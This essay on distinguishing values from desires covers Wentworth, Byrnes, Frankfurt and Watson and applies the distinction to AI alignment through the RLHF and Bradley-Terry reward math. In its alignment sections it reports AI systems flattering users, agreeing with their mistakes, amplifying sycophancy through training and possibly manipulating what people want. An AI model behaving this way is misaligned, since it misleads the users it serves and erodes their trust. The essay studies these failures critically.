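### Two ashamed men

Gay men are a central example in Wentworth's post. They mostly can't control whom they are attracted to, and social disapproval seldom changes the attraction. The disapproval may add shame, or lead a man to hide his feelings and end up alone. The post measures values by yearning, so it counts the attraction as one of his values and the disapproval as part of Goodness.

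A commenter compared this man with a heroin addict whose society strongly disapproves of heroin. Of everything the addict can imagine, heroin produces by far the strongest yearning, and nothing that used to appeal to him can compete. By the post's measure, heroin is among his values, and his society's disapproval again counts as Goodness. The commenter challenged Wentworth to state the relevant difference between the two men. To show that the challenge didn't depend on sympathy for gay people, they said the contrast would remain if the first man instead had a fetish that they disapproved of and thought society should stigmatise.

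The commenter explains the difference between the men by whether they are right about what they want to want. The addict correctly believes that he wants to be rid of his desire, while the other man mistakenly believes the same about himself.

This explanation relies on endorsement, but neither Frankfurt's conditions nor Watson's would produce it, because both men sincerely want to be free of their desires and judge them bad. To call one of them mistaken, we need a way to show that he is. We could use Sayre-McCord and Smith's idea of robustness and ask whose rejection of his desire would survive more information and experience. The addict probably knows what heroin is doing to him, and learning more would give him further reasons to quit. The gay man may be ashamed because he believes nobody could respect him, and a few years among people who do might end the shame. But if his shame survived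 everything he could learn, this test would imply that he had been right about himself, which many people would find hard to accept.

Judging the men by their actions gives a worse result. The addict uses heroin every day, so by this standard he values it. If the gay man has been celibate all his life, he seems to value respectability more than love. We could count the desires people resist as values too, but then both men value what they are ashamed of, and the contrast between them disappears.

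Wentworth's better answer is to look at where the rewards come from. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* treats a drug rush as interference with the reward signal, because drugs are well known to corrupt that signal. No drug is producing the gay man's attraction. But his shame may come largely from what other people taught him, like the social scripts that people mistake for their own values in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. Wentworth's comments suggest a rule for such influences, using the example of a girl who loves a certain style of clothes. The style is part of her values if it attracts her directly, but not if her feeling is mostly social anxiety or a yearning to be liked. By that rule, much of the gay man's shame is weak evidence about his values.

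But if heroin can overwrite values, as Wentworth also says, a man who has used it for twenty years may now value it. The two remarks are compatible if a rush is a misleading signal and a long addiction is a lasting change, but Wentworth gives no rule for when interference becomes change. A commenter on the Harry Potter post suggested that people can recognise which changes in values are "legal", such as developing sexual desire at puberty, and which are illegal, such as developing a heroin addiction. Most readers will agree about both examples, but people who despise homosexuality would presumably call the gay man's desires illegal too, so we would still need a way to decide whose sense of legality is correct.

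Byrnes's theory explains why the two men have such similar experiences. Each imagines how other people would see him, finds that image shameful and comes to regard his desire as an intrusion. The theory also suggests that they would respond differently to new friends. Among people who admire gay couples, the gay man should begin to see his attraction as part of who he is. Among people who admire heroin, the addict might begin to see his craving the same way, and Byrnes notes that some people do say they value a drug and think it's awesome. But the addict would still be losing his health and perhaps his job. Byrnes allows that people can dislike an idea of themselves for reasons unrelated to approval, so the addict should keep more of his objection than the gay man would. The men therefore differ in what they would come to value, but for now the theory puts both desires outside their values.

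### An errand with no appeal

The errand for a sick friend looks like a counterexample to measuring values by yearning, because the person approves of helping but finds the thought of the trip annoying. Wentworth's best defence is his distinction elsewhere in the discussion between what people value for itself and what they value as a means, which may give no pleasant feeling at all. His own experience suggests how to apply it. When he imagines having a mathematical theory of how minds work inside, he first feels a mild "ugh", because he has tried to make one and failed. He feels yearning when he sets that aside and pictures the finished theory. So perhaps the person running the errand should check for yearning while picturing the friend eating soup rather than the trip to the shop.

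This will work for many people. Others, especially if they are tired or low, may feel nothing even then, and still go because they think it matters. People can also lack feeling about things other than errands. One commenter said that having a room to sleep in is among the things they care about most, but they feel very little when they think about it. Another finds a new relationship much more appealing than the same relationship ten years later, even though the later one is worth far more to them. Yearning seems to fade when people are confident of keeping what they have, so it is a poor measure of how much they value it.

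Byrnes requires that both the thing and the idea of oneself pursuing it be appealing, which raises a related difficulty. By this test, the person doesn't value the shopping trip but probably does value the friend's recovery. Byrnes needs a way to choose between these descriptions of what the person is pursuing.

In his grid, Alexander adds approving to wanting and liking. He uses "approving" to mean having thoughts in favour of something and accepting those thoughts as one's own. Each of the three attitudes can be present or absent, and Alexander gives an example of each of the eight combinations.

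| Wanting | Liking | Approving | Alexander's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Romantic love |
| Yes | Yes | No | Heroin, for an addict who wishes he weren't one |
| Yes | No | Yes | Disc golf, which he plays daily and finds infuriating |
| Yes | No | No | Coffee, for a friend who no longer enjoys it but feels she has to have it |
| No | Yes | Yes | Reading non-fiction, which he rarely gets round to |
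| No | No | Yes | Working in a soup kitchen |
| No | Yes | No | Heroin, for someone who has never been addicted |
| No | No | No | Torture |

The errand belongs in the same row as working in a soup kitchen, at least for someone who has to force themselves to go. Soup kitchen work may belong in another row for some people, since a commenter had heard that it feels good once people try it.

The grid also shows that liking something is not enough for valuing it. Someone who has never taken heroin might well like it if they tried it, but nobody would say that they value it. On Wentworth and Lorell's view, Alexander might be expected to conclude that he was wrong to think he valued disc golf, because he feels only stress and anger while playing. But he also seethes when something stops him from playing, and he approves of the exercise and the time with his family. Wentworth and Lorell could say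 that he gets so angry about a missed shot because the game matters to him. That is plausible, but if both enjoyment and anger can be evidence that someone values a game, the conclusion depends mostly on how the person interprets the reward.

### The verdicts side by side

The table shows what each account implies about the examples. "Desire" here means a mere desire.

| | Endorsement | Action | Source of reward | Imagined approval |
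|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratching an itchy nose | Desire | Value, while it moves the person | Minor value | Desire |
| Having children | Value | Value, if the person acts on the wish | Value | Value, if the idea of wanting them also appeals |
| Heroin, for the ashamed addict | Desire | Value | Misleading signal at first, perhaps a value later | Desire |
| Love, for the ashamed gay man | Desire, unless he is wrong about what he wants to want | Value, if he acts on it | Value | Desire, while the shame lasts |
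| Shopping for a sick friend | Value | Value, if the person goes | Value, if the friend's recovery appeals | Value, if the friend's recovery also appeals |

The wish for children can count as a value on every account. For the other examples, each account has an awkward implication or needs an added condition. Looking at the source of rewards gives the most natural results for the two ashamed men, if the addiction is recent. But it assumes that the drug misleads the brain and sexual attraction doesn't. That assumption is reasonable, but it comes from what we already believe about drugs and love rather than from the rewards themselves.

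### Four unreliable signs

People often identify a value as a motive that is long-term, that is stable, that the person approves of, or that the person refuses to give up. Each of these signs can mislead. An addict might spend years training for a job in a hospital pharmacy to be near the drugs, even though he doesn't value using them. Someone who stops to comfort a lost child acts on a value that concerns only the next few minutes.

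A commenter on Wentworth's post invented a case in which stability fails to separate values from desires. As a child, Alex learned from bad experiences that doing a certain thing would keep them safe. As an adult, they realise that this is no longer remotely true, but they still feel a strong urge to do it, which they would like to delete and can't. Values can also change. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes lists among ordinary human intuitions the idea that it is normal and good for people's goals and values to change over the years. Raibley can exclude Alex's urge by requiring stable *identification* with a goal, since Alex has never identified with the urge as an adult. But a convert who loses a new faith after a year may have valued it deeply while it lasted.

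A gay man who is ashamed of his love doesn't approve of it, but many people would still call it a value. People can also approve of a desire without having the corresponding value. One LessWrong commenter noticed that when they say on reflection that they want to do something, they often partly mean that they want to be seen as someone who does it, or fear being seen as someone who doesn't. Such a person may approve of wanting to read philosophy while caring very little about philosophy.

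People can resist losing a desire they don't value, as the procrastinator does, but they can also willingly give up a desire for something they do value. Suppose that a button would bring peace on earth, but only by deleting one man's desire for peace. If he values peace, he should press it, because he wants peace and his desire for it is mostly useful as a means. People usually protect their values because they expect to be needed in carrying them out, but the button would bring peace without his further help.

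### What the disagreement is about

Byrnes and Wentworth disagree partly about how people come to disown a desire, which is a psychological question that experiments could test. Medicines that reduce cravings already do part of what the deletion button would do. Researchers could ask people which of their desires they would reduce if they could, and separately ask what the people they admire think of those desires. If Byrnes is right, the two sets of answers should be closely related, and they should shift when people change their friends. Researchers could also follow people who leave a community that condemns them, and compare them with addicts who move in with other users.

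Even complete recordings of the brain might not be enough to determine a person's values. Some researchers identify values with the brain's estimates of how much reward actions will bring, or with the reward it assigns to outcomes. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that both accounts are incomplete for humans and other animals. If she is right, two people could match on both measures and still differ in their values.

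Another part of the disagreement is about the word "values", as when Byrnes complains that Wentworth calls desires values. Towards the end of their exchange about the itchy nose, Wentworth said they agreed more than he had thought. Both would want the AI to do something about the itch, but they differ over whether to call the wish a value. We could settle the question of wording by asking people unfamiliar with the debate to sort examples like those in the table. Their answers might vary between languages, or between "What do you value?" and "What are your values?", in which case the word would have no single ordinary meaning.

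Wentworth recommends replacing a word with an invented one, such as "Bixness", to catch people who rely on the word's associations. We can test his own account this way by using "bix" to mean whatever a person's brain infers to explain its rewards. The claim that Clara was wrong about her bix when she felt disgusted by the ant larvae is still interesting. But "an AI should give Clara her bix" plainly needs an argument, and that need is easy to overlook when the claim uses the word "values".

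That argument would have to show which wishes deserve to be served, and people can disagree about this even when they agree about the psychology and about what "values" means. A commenter on *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* describes a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts somebody but doesn't endorse hurting people, and so avoids it. Few would want an AI to help him hurt people. Another commenter, on *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, raised the harder case of a sadist who enjoys torturing animals and refrains only because everyone taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth answered that this sadist has practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping his friends, but that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then according to their own values they should do it. He also says he would try to stop someone who really wanted to harm other people. So even on his account,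 showing that someone values something doesn't show that anyone should help them get it. A third commenter would give the sadist simulated animals and protect the real ones.

Theories of welfare disagree about milder examples. Heathwood holds that only attractions count, so getting the shopping done doesn't in itself make the shopper's life go better, but love would improve the gay man's life even while he is ashamed of wanting it. Raibley starts from the view that it is good for people to realise the goals and relationships with which they strongly and stably identify. That view counts the errand as good for the shopper but, in its simplest form, doesn't count love as good for the gay man. Raibley considers the objection that people's values can fail to match their physical and emotional needs, and he revises the view to give consciously held values a more limited role.

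No experiment could settle which of these theories an AI should follow, because they disagree about what is good for a person. Hindsight may still help. A gay man who has come to accept himself will rarely wish that someone had deleted his attraction when he was nineteen, and a recovered addict will rarely wish that his friends had bought him more heroin. But hindsight is biased towards what happened, so if someone had deleted the attraction, the man might now be grateful for that too.

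## Why alignment research treats values and desires alike

Most researchers who train AI systems do so without choosing between these theories. They ask people to pick the better of two answers, train a model to write more answers like the ones people picked, and often describe the result as alignment with human values. But people may pick an answer because it appeals to them in the moment or because it fits a lasting principle, and the usual training data does not record which.

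### An audit of 94 papers

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and answered the same 13 questions about each. In 79% of the papers, the researchers neither defined nor described values. In 82%, they used preferences as a proxy for values, while in 9% they treated principles as the basis of values. In 87%, the approach involved utility maximisation, which means modelling an agent as maximising a total numerical score, or training it to do so. The annotators judged that 90% of the papers treated values as measurable. So in at least 69%, researchers treated values as measurable without defining or describing them.

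Smart and colleagues began their sample with four highly cited papers. One, from 2017, described training agents on human comparisons of their behaviour. Two, from 2021 and 2022, concerned assistants meant to be helpful and harmless, and the fourth, from 2022, introduced InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. The researchers then collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, sorted them by citation count, and discarded those that used "value alignment" only in passing.

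All four starting papers are about learning from human feedback, and researchers who cite them are likely to work with preference data, so the figures of 82% and 87% partly reflect where the search began. Smart and colleagues find the 87% unsurprising because utility maximisation is built into the method. The audit covers one large and influential branch of alignment research up to 2024, not the whole field or later work.

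The choice of starting papers does less to explain why 79% of the papers didn't define values, since researchers who use preference data can still define their terms. But it is difficult to judge whether a paper defines values. Pairs of annotators agreed in 75% of cases, and they would have agreed in about 67% (0.79² + 0.21²) by chance if each had answered "no" for a random 79% of the papers. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.22. It was 0.47 for whether values were preferences or principles, and 0.37 for utility maximisation. It is safer to conclude that most of the papers leave values undefined than to rely on the exact percentage.

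Researchers can also use preferences as a stand-in for values without believing that they are values. Someone who uses preference data to test a faster training method may have no opinion on whether the two are the same. The InstructGPT paper warns that its procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the hired raters and the researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. Another paper in the sample states the assumption that a very capable model can be made safe enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving the hard philosophical questions about values. These researchers have noticed the question and postponed it, but in the meantime they still have to decide how their training method treats people's choices.

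### One number per answer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a language model writes two answers to a prompt and a rater picks one. Researchers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. To get from choices to scores, they usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default for this purpose. If *r*(*x*, *a*) is the score of answer *a* to prompt *x*, the probability that a rater picks *a* over *b* is

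P(*a* ≻ *b* | *x*) = exp(*r*(*x*, *a*)) / [exp(*r*(*x*, *a*)) + exp(*r*(*x*, *b*))] = σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*))

where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). Two answers with equal scores each have a probability of 1/2, and an answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the average of

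−log σ(*r*(*x*, chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected)).

Only differences between a reward model's scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing. This is one reason not to read a score as an absolute amount of value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the reward model a proxy, not an absolute measuring device.

Suppose Anna's sister asks a chatbot about her plan to open a café. Answer F flatters her by calling the plan wonderful. Answer H is honest and says the café will probably fail within a year. Ravi, a rater, picks F because he enjoys reading it. He hasn't thought about how a chatbot should treat people. Marta also enjoys F more, but she picks H because she believes nobody should mislead a person about their savings. The dataset gains one row with F chosen and H rejected, and another with H chosen and F rejected, but neither row records whether the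 rater chose out of enjoyment or principle.

Now suppose there are 100 raters, 60 like Ravi and 40 like Marta. If *d* is the score of F minus the score of H, the probability of their choices is

L(*d*) = σ(*d*)⁶⁰ × [1 − σ(*d*)]⁴⁰

This is highest when σ(*d*) = 0.6, which makes *d* = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. The flattering answer gets the higher score.

Now suppose that, of 100 different raters, 60 pick F on principle, because they think a person taking a risk deserves encouragement, and 40 pick H because they enjoy blunt writing. L(*d*) is the same as before, so *d* is again 0.41. The score cannot show that liking favoured flattery among the first 100 raters and honesty among the second, because the formula doesn't include their reasons.

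The same score could also come from one rater who answered 100 times and kept changing their mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a real case in which people's choices about who should receive a donated kidney shifted over several days. The choices alone could not show why the participants' preferences had changed.

Training can then turn a modest majority into something close to unanimity. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard training objective, which rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. Its ideal solution is

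π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(β *r*(*x*, *y*))

where π₀ is the original model's probability of giving answer *y*, π is its probability after training, and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the original model gave F and H equally often, the odds of F become exp(0.41β), or 1.5^β. With β = 1, the model gives the flattering answer 60% of the time, just as the raters did. With β = 5 it does so 88% of the time, and with β = 10, 98%. Forty raters out of a hundred chose honesty, but the trained model would hardly ever show it.

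More comparisons would help only to some extent. If researchers tracked who chose what over many prompts, they might notice that Marta's choices follow accuracy and Ravi's follow warmth. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that when raters differ, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of types among them, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Even a researcher who knew that Ravi consistently favours warmth would not know whether he merely likes it or believes in it. He might also have skimmed both answers and picked the one with the friendlier opening. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, different combinations of what raters want, pay attention to and choose by default can explain the same comparisons.

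One person can also choose sometimes by liking and sometimes by principle. Suppose Marta sees a third answer, V, which praises the plan in vague terms. She picks F over V, because they seem about equally honest and F is more fun to read. She picks V over H, again because it is more pleasant. But she picks H over F, because next to H the lie in F is obvious. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, since F would have to score higher than V, V higher than H, and H higher than F. If each pair comes up equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, which is also what it would do if Marta had no preferences among them.

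### Attempts to separate the targets

The reward model's score has to represent the designers' aim, so several writers have tried to list the possible aims. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six. The table applies them to Karim, who is trying to quit smoking. He tells a shopping assistant to "order the usual", thinking only of food, and forgets that his usual order includes cigarettes.

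| Target | What the assistant would order | Gabriel's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The usual order, with cigarettes | Taking people literally can give them what they asked for and not what they wanted |
| Expressed intentions | The food he had in mind | People can intend things that are irrational, misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Cigarettes, since he buys them every week | People choose things that harm them, wish harm on others, and learn to want little when they have had little |
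| Informed preferences or desires | Whatever he would want if he were rational and informed, probably not cigarettes | A rational and informed person can still want to harm themselves or others |
| Interest or well-being | Whatever is best for him, so no cigarettes | Something can be in a person's interest and still be wrong, such as stealing |
| Values | What it morally ought to order, perhaps avoiding goods made with forced labour | People disagree about what is right and about who should decide |

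Even this list does not separate values from desires the way Frankfurt and Watson do. Preferences and desires share a row, and "values" are roughly facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. Gabriel adds that in practice an AI would have to follow somebody's beliefs about those facts. None of the rows is simply what Karim cares about. Informed preferences come closest, but Karim already knows what cigarettes do to him and may reason well about how to get them. He still wants both to smoke and to stop. To decide which want the assistant should serve, its designers would need an account of endorsement or something like it.

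Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the dominant approach to alignment "preferentist" because it takes people's preferences as basic, both when it models what people do and when it decides what an AI should do. They object that "preference" is a thin concept because it only puts two options in order. That order can reflect a disposition to choose, a liking, or a judgement about which option is better all things considered. Marta is disposed to choose the honest answer and judges it better, but she likes the flattering one more. A dataset that records only her "preference" doesn't distinguish between these.

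"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are at best proxies for values. It proposes modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options under concepts such as honesty and kindness, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then decides. The weighing may not produce a complete ranking, because two options can be good in such different ways that neither is better overall. In experiments, people ranked the same bets differently when choosing between them than when bidding on them, which also suggests that people work out at least some of their preferences on the spot.

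This matters most when an AI has to predict what someone would want in a new situation. If it is told that Marta chose H for its honesty, it can guess that she would also want a doctor to tell patients the truth. Given only her choice of H over F, it might conclude that she likes short answers or dislikes cafés.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, however, do not distinguish values from desires. Their list of possible reasons for a preference includes desires, such as the desire to avoid pain, as well as judgements of worth and acts of will. By "values" they mean evaluative concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, but a person can apply such a concept correctly without caring about it, and a con man, for example, needs to know exactly what counts as honest. Their account explains what a preference leaves out, but to learn whether someone values honesty, we would still have to find out what part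 the concept plays in their life.

They also point to a confusion about the word "reward". Researchers use it for a biological learning signal, for how desirable a state is in itself, for how useful a state is as a means, and for a goal, so it covers desires, intentions and values. The usual mathematics makes this worse by adding up a separate reward for each moment. Keeping a promise is hard to express in this form, because whether returning a book today keeps a promise depends on what someone said last month. Designers can include the promise in their description of today's situation, but only if they know in advance that it will matter.

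Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend aligning an AI with norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and they would have the people affected negotiate those norms. Under a norm of honesty, the chatbot would answer Anna's sister honestly regardless of what Ravi enjoys reading. This is a sensible way to build an assistant while philosophers disagree. But the people negotiating the norms will argue partly from what they value and partly from what they would like, and somebody will still have to decide how much each should count.

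Recent work has tried to record more than which of two answers people choose. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who had described in their own words how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%, while most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter. But some people who asked for truthfulness wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to state unpopular views. Many also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, which a choice between two answers cannot express. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticise RLHF for treating all feedback alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. Their own data only partly solves this problem, because the answers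 averaged 40 words and a person can write "be truthful" without being deeply committed to it. Others have asked for reasons at greater length. Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, for example, had a chatbot interview people about their values.

One set of grading instructions in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) lists a user's long-term goal and an immediate preference that conflicts with it. The grader judges whether the chatbot has drifted towards supporting the preference, for instance by playing down what the goal requires. This test would catch a chatbot that helped Karim find reasons to smoke, but it relies on time horizon, which is an unreliable sign of what a person values.

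Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes a proposal closer to Watson's view, in which Edelman and colleagues want every value an AI follows to come with a justification, so that wants produced by addiction or manipulation don't set the standard. Manipulation is a particular problem for preference-based alignment, because an AI could satisfy people by changing what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, a system that respects people's agency and one that shapes their wishes to suit itself can look equally successful.

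### The dispute over "human values"

Some of the vagueness is deliberate. *Don't Use the Phrase "Human Values"* objects that the phrase hides the difference between what people prefer and what is morally good, and that writers often leave unclear which humans they mean. It also objects that the phrase lets writers assume without argument that people would come to value the same things if they were wiser, or that whatever most people value must be good to pursue. In November 2025 Wentworth replied that the ambiguity is "a feature, not a bug" and gave two reasons.

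His practical reason for using a vague term is that newcomers to alignment immediately start arguing about which values an AI should have. Everyone has opinions about this, and nobody gets clear feedback when they are wrong. He compares it to a committee that is planning a nuclear power plant but spends most of its time on the colour of the bike shed. He thinks the central technical problem is understanding how minds work and how to point one reliably at anything at all. A vague term lets each listener supply their own target and move on to the technical problem.

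His other reason applies even when AI isn't the topic. He wants to talk about something in people that is not preference, utility, morality or goals, and he cannot yet explain exactly what it is, so he uses "values" as a placeholder until he understands it better. This is reasonable, because people talked about heat long before anyone knew what it was, and an early definition might have described the wrong thing.

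The response to Wentworth's practical reason was that being vague makes sense as a strategy but is bad for discussion, because readers won't know the vagueness is intentional. The suggested replacements were "alignment target" and "developer's goal". Wentworth largely agreed, and said he usually prefers such terms where they fit. They also seem better for his purpose, because "alignment target" leaves the target just as open without suggesting that whatever ends up in the AI will be something people care about.

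Wentworth's use of "values" as a placeholder is easier to defend, but it doesn't justify the practice that the audit found. He avoids the word "preferences" because he thinks it would name the wrong thing, whereas 82% of the audited papers already use preferences in place of the placeholder. Once researchers have fitted a score to people's choices, their method has a definite target, even if they still leave open what the target should be. They can say exactly what they used, for example "which of two answers 40 contractors picked". Shard theorists also count unwanted motives as values, but they say so explicitly.

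One commenter offered a more radical defence, arguing that nobody yet has a good enough theory of preferences, desires and values to keep the words apart. A person who says they want to go to the shop may only want the food they expect to find there, and will stop wanting to go when they learn it's closed. The commenter thought values such as autonomy might turn out to be similar, so people should notice what their concepts could obscure and not expect clear language to fix everything. Another commenter said that "preferences" and "moral goodness" are about as ambiguous as "human values" until somebody clarifies them.

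They are right about "preferences", as the three readings of that word show. But writers don't need a finished theory to say whose preferences they mean and which ones, as the post recommends. A researcher can report that raters chose the flattering answer without knowing what valuing is, but needs further evidence to report that the raters value flattery.

### When the difference matters

Treating choices as values is harmless when liking and principle favour the same answer. If one computer program works and the other crashes, Ravi and Marta will both pick the one that works, whether they go by liking or by principle. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) states a similar condition for systems that learn from how long people stay engaged. A system that maximises engagement also serves people's interests if the time they spend is proportional to what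 they get out of it, but not if they linger on things that do them no good.

There is some evidence that ordinary preference data is less skewed towards flattery than critics fear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how far answers in three large datasets agreed with the user. In one, the preferred answer agreed more than the rejected answer in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, so many raters may have been rewarding accuracy.

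The datasets differed sharply when users made mistaken claims about morality or about other people. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they prefer, voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values, raters slightly favoured answers that agreed less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's voters may pick what they personally like, while Community Alignment's raters judge more with values in mind. That would fit the difference between Ravi and Marta well, but the datasets also contain different people and conversations, so the way each project asked for judgements may not be the cause.

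A small gap in the data can still matter after training. Shapira and colleagues gave reward models questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. On roughly 30–40% of these prompts, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected them. Selecting the highest-scoring of many replies from a language model made agreement with users' errors more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The same method can therefore strengthen honesty or flattery, depending on which kind of reply scores higher. Agreement may score higher because raters find it kind or because they share the user's mistake.

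A reward model can also apply a rater's liking for something in one kind of answer to other kinds. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if many of the preferred answers are polite, a Bradley-Terry reward model may give politeness more weight even where it is irrelevant. A rater who enjoys a warm reply about a birthday poem has not said that a chatbot should be equally warm about a failing café.

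The clearest evidence of harm comes from people who regretted what they had done with a chatbot's help. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines values as deeper guiding principles, in contrast to shallow preferences tied to particular occasions. The study searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average. But approval was well below average where there were signs that a user had actually acted against their values, and those signs often included regret. Some users who had sent partners or relatives messages written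 by Claude later said things like "it wasn't me".

Here a conflict between what people liked and what they valued had consequences, and a rating given before the message went out would not have shown it. The evidence is limited because users chose whether to leave a rating and rated whole conversations, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Sharma and colleagues also allow that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to an AI, in which case their approval might reflect what they value. But those who said "it wasn't me" were disowning what they had done, much as an unwilling addict disowns a craving.

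Training on named values instead of raters' choices would not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria, then used the grades to train a small language model. Criteria that emphasised these values led to about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played them down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to increase such agreement, and randomly picked values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, many people value supportiveness, and the judge could interpret it as a reason to tell users what they wanted to hear.

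A cheaper test would ask the same raters which answer in each pair they enjoyed more and which one the chatbot ought to give. Marta would choose F for one question and H for the other. Ravi might do the same if asked. Where the two choices nearly always match, as they probably would for working computer code, a single score loses little information. Where they often differ, researchers would have to decide which choice to train on instead of leaving that decision to the formula.

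## Whether value claims can leave the distinction undefined

People rarely explain how a value differs from a desire before saying that something is good, healthy or worth doing, and often they don't need to. "You should see a doctor about that lump" is good advice whether the listener values being alive or merely wants it. But some claims about value do depend on the difference. In *Value Claims (In Particular) Are Usually Bullshit* (2024), Wentworth argues that most claims about what is good or bad survive because people like passing them on, not because they help anyone. To judge whether he is right, we need to know what would count as helping.

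### Why useless claims might spread

Wentworth uses "meme" to mean an idea that people copy from one another. He calls a meme parasitic if its main function is to spread rather than to provide value to the people who pass it on. One example he gives is "share to support X". He expects parasitic memes to be claims about value more often than claims about fact.

His first premise is that facts constrain one another. He takes this from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), in which someone tells a geologist that a pebble came from a particular beach. If it didn't, the geologist may see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock, or not worn enough. Yudkowsky allows that some liars get away with it, and Wentworth makes an exception for religions and ideologies that undermine a person's whole way of judging evidence. Otherwise, a false factual claim is likely to clash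 with something people already know, whereas a false claim about value seldom does. For example, it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove the claim that eating yellow cherries from Switzerland is especially virtuous.

People who believe a value claim also have a motive to repeat it. If the cherries are virtuous and few people know, telling a friend about them is kind. Warning a friend about something bad is kind for the same reason.

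Some invented numbers show how much a lack of correction could matter. Suppose that two false claims each have 1,000 believers, and that every month ten believers persuade two more people. One claim is factual, and three in ten of its believers give it up each month after running into contrary evidence. The other is about value, and only one in ten gives it up. If *q* is the share who give up, the number of believers after *t* months is

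1,000 × (1 + 0.2 − *q*)^*t*

After a year, the factual claim has about 280 believers and the value claim about 3,140. The formula includes no term for whether a claim benefits its believers. But useful claims can spread by the same process, so this doesn't show that most value claims are useless.

Wentworth turns to genetics for that. Transposons are stretches of DNA that copy themselves and insert the copies elsewhere in the genome. He thought they were a curiosity until he learned that about half of human DNA consists of dead transposons, which can no longer copy themselves because of mutations. He reasons that if parasites can fill half the genome, it is natural to guess that most value claims are parasites too.

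The figure is about right. *The "mobile bricks" of human evolution* (Modenini and Abondio, 2026) gives 45% from the first analysis of the human genome, and 54% from a newer one that also counts other repetitive sequences. It also confirms that the vast majority of transposons can no longer move. But these dead transposons stay in the genome because cells copy all their DNA when they divide, regardless of its function. Claims aren't copied automatically, so one that nobody repeats soon disappears. The abundance of dead transposons is therefore poor evidence about the claims in circulation.

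A DNA sequence that began as a parasite can also become useful. Between 18% and 31% of the places where human cells start reading DNA overlap with transposons, though Modenini and Abondio caution that a sequence can help control genes without making a measurable difference to the body. Similarly, a claim might start to spread for no good reason and later serve people well.

### Health claims and the word "mostly"

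Wentworth reached his view by reading many papers on the science of ageing. Whenever he mentions this to more than about five people, somebody asks what to eat or which supplements to take. He noticed that the papers and blog posts that answered such questions were almost always the least reliable. For true information, he recommends sources that only investigate mechanisms, such as whether a protein called FoxO plays a part in the inflammation of arthritis.

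One commenter on *Value Claims (In Particular) Are Usually Bullshit* pointed out that "X is healthy" is a factual claim. It would help people if it were true, but it's false and most listeners can't check it. The commenter suggested that two other properties explain why such claims spread: people have a reason to care about them, and the claims have few connections to anything else those people believe. Wentworth basically agreed, calling health a borderline case that is technically factual but works in practice like a value claim.

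This is a large concession, because some other claims have both properties and some value claims don't. A rumour about a coming war gives people plenty of reason to care, and most of them can't check it. By contrast, a commenter described what they called error claims. If a program crashes whenever someone uses a certain feature, "that's a bug" is a judgement that something is bad, but a programmer can reproduce the crash and trace it through the code. So whether a claim is about value is at best a rough guide to whether it deserves suspicion.

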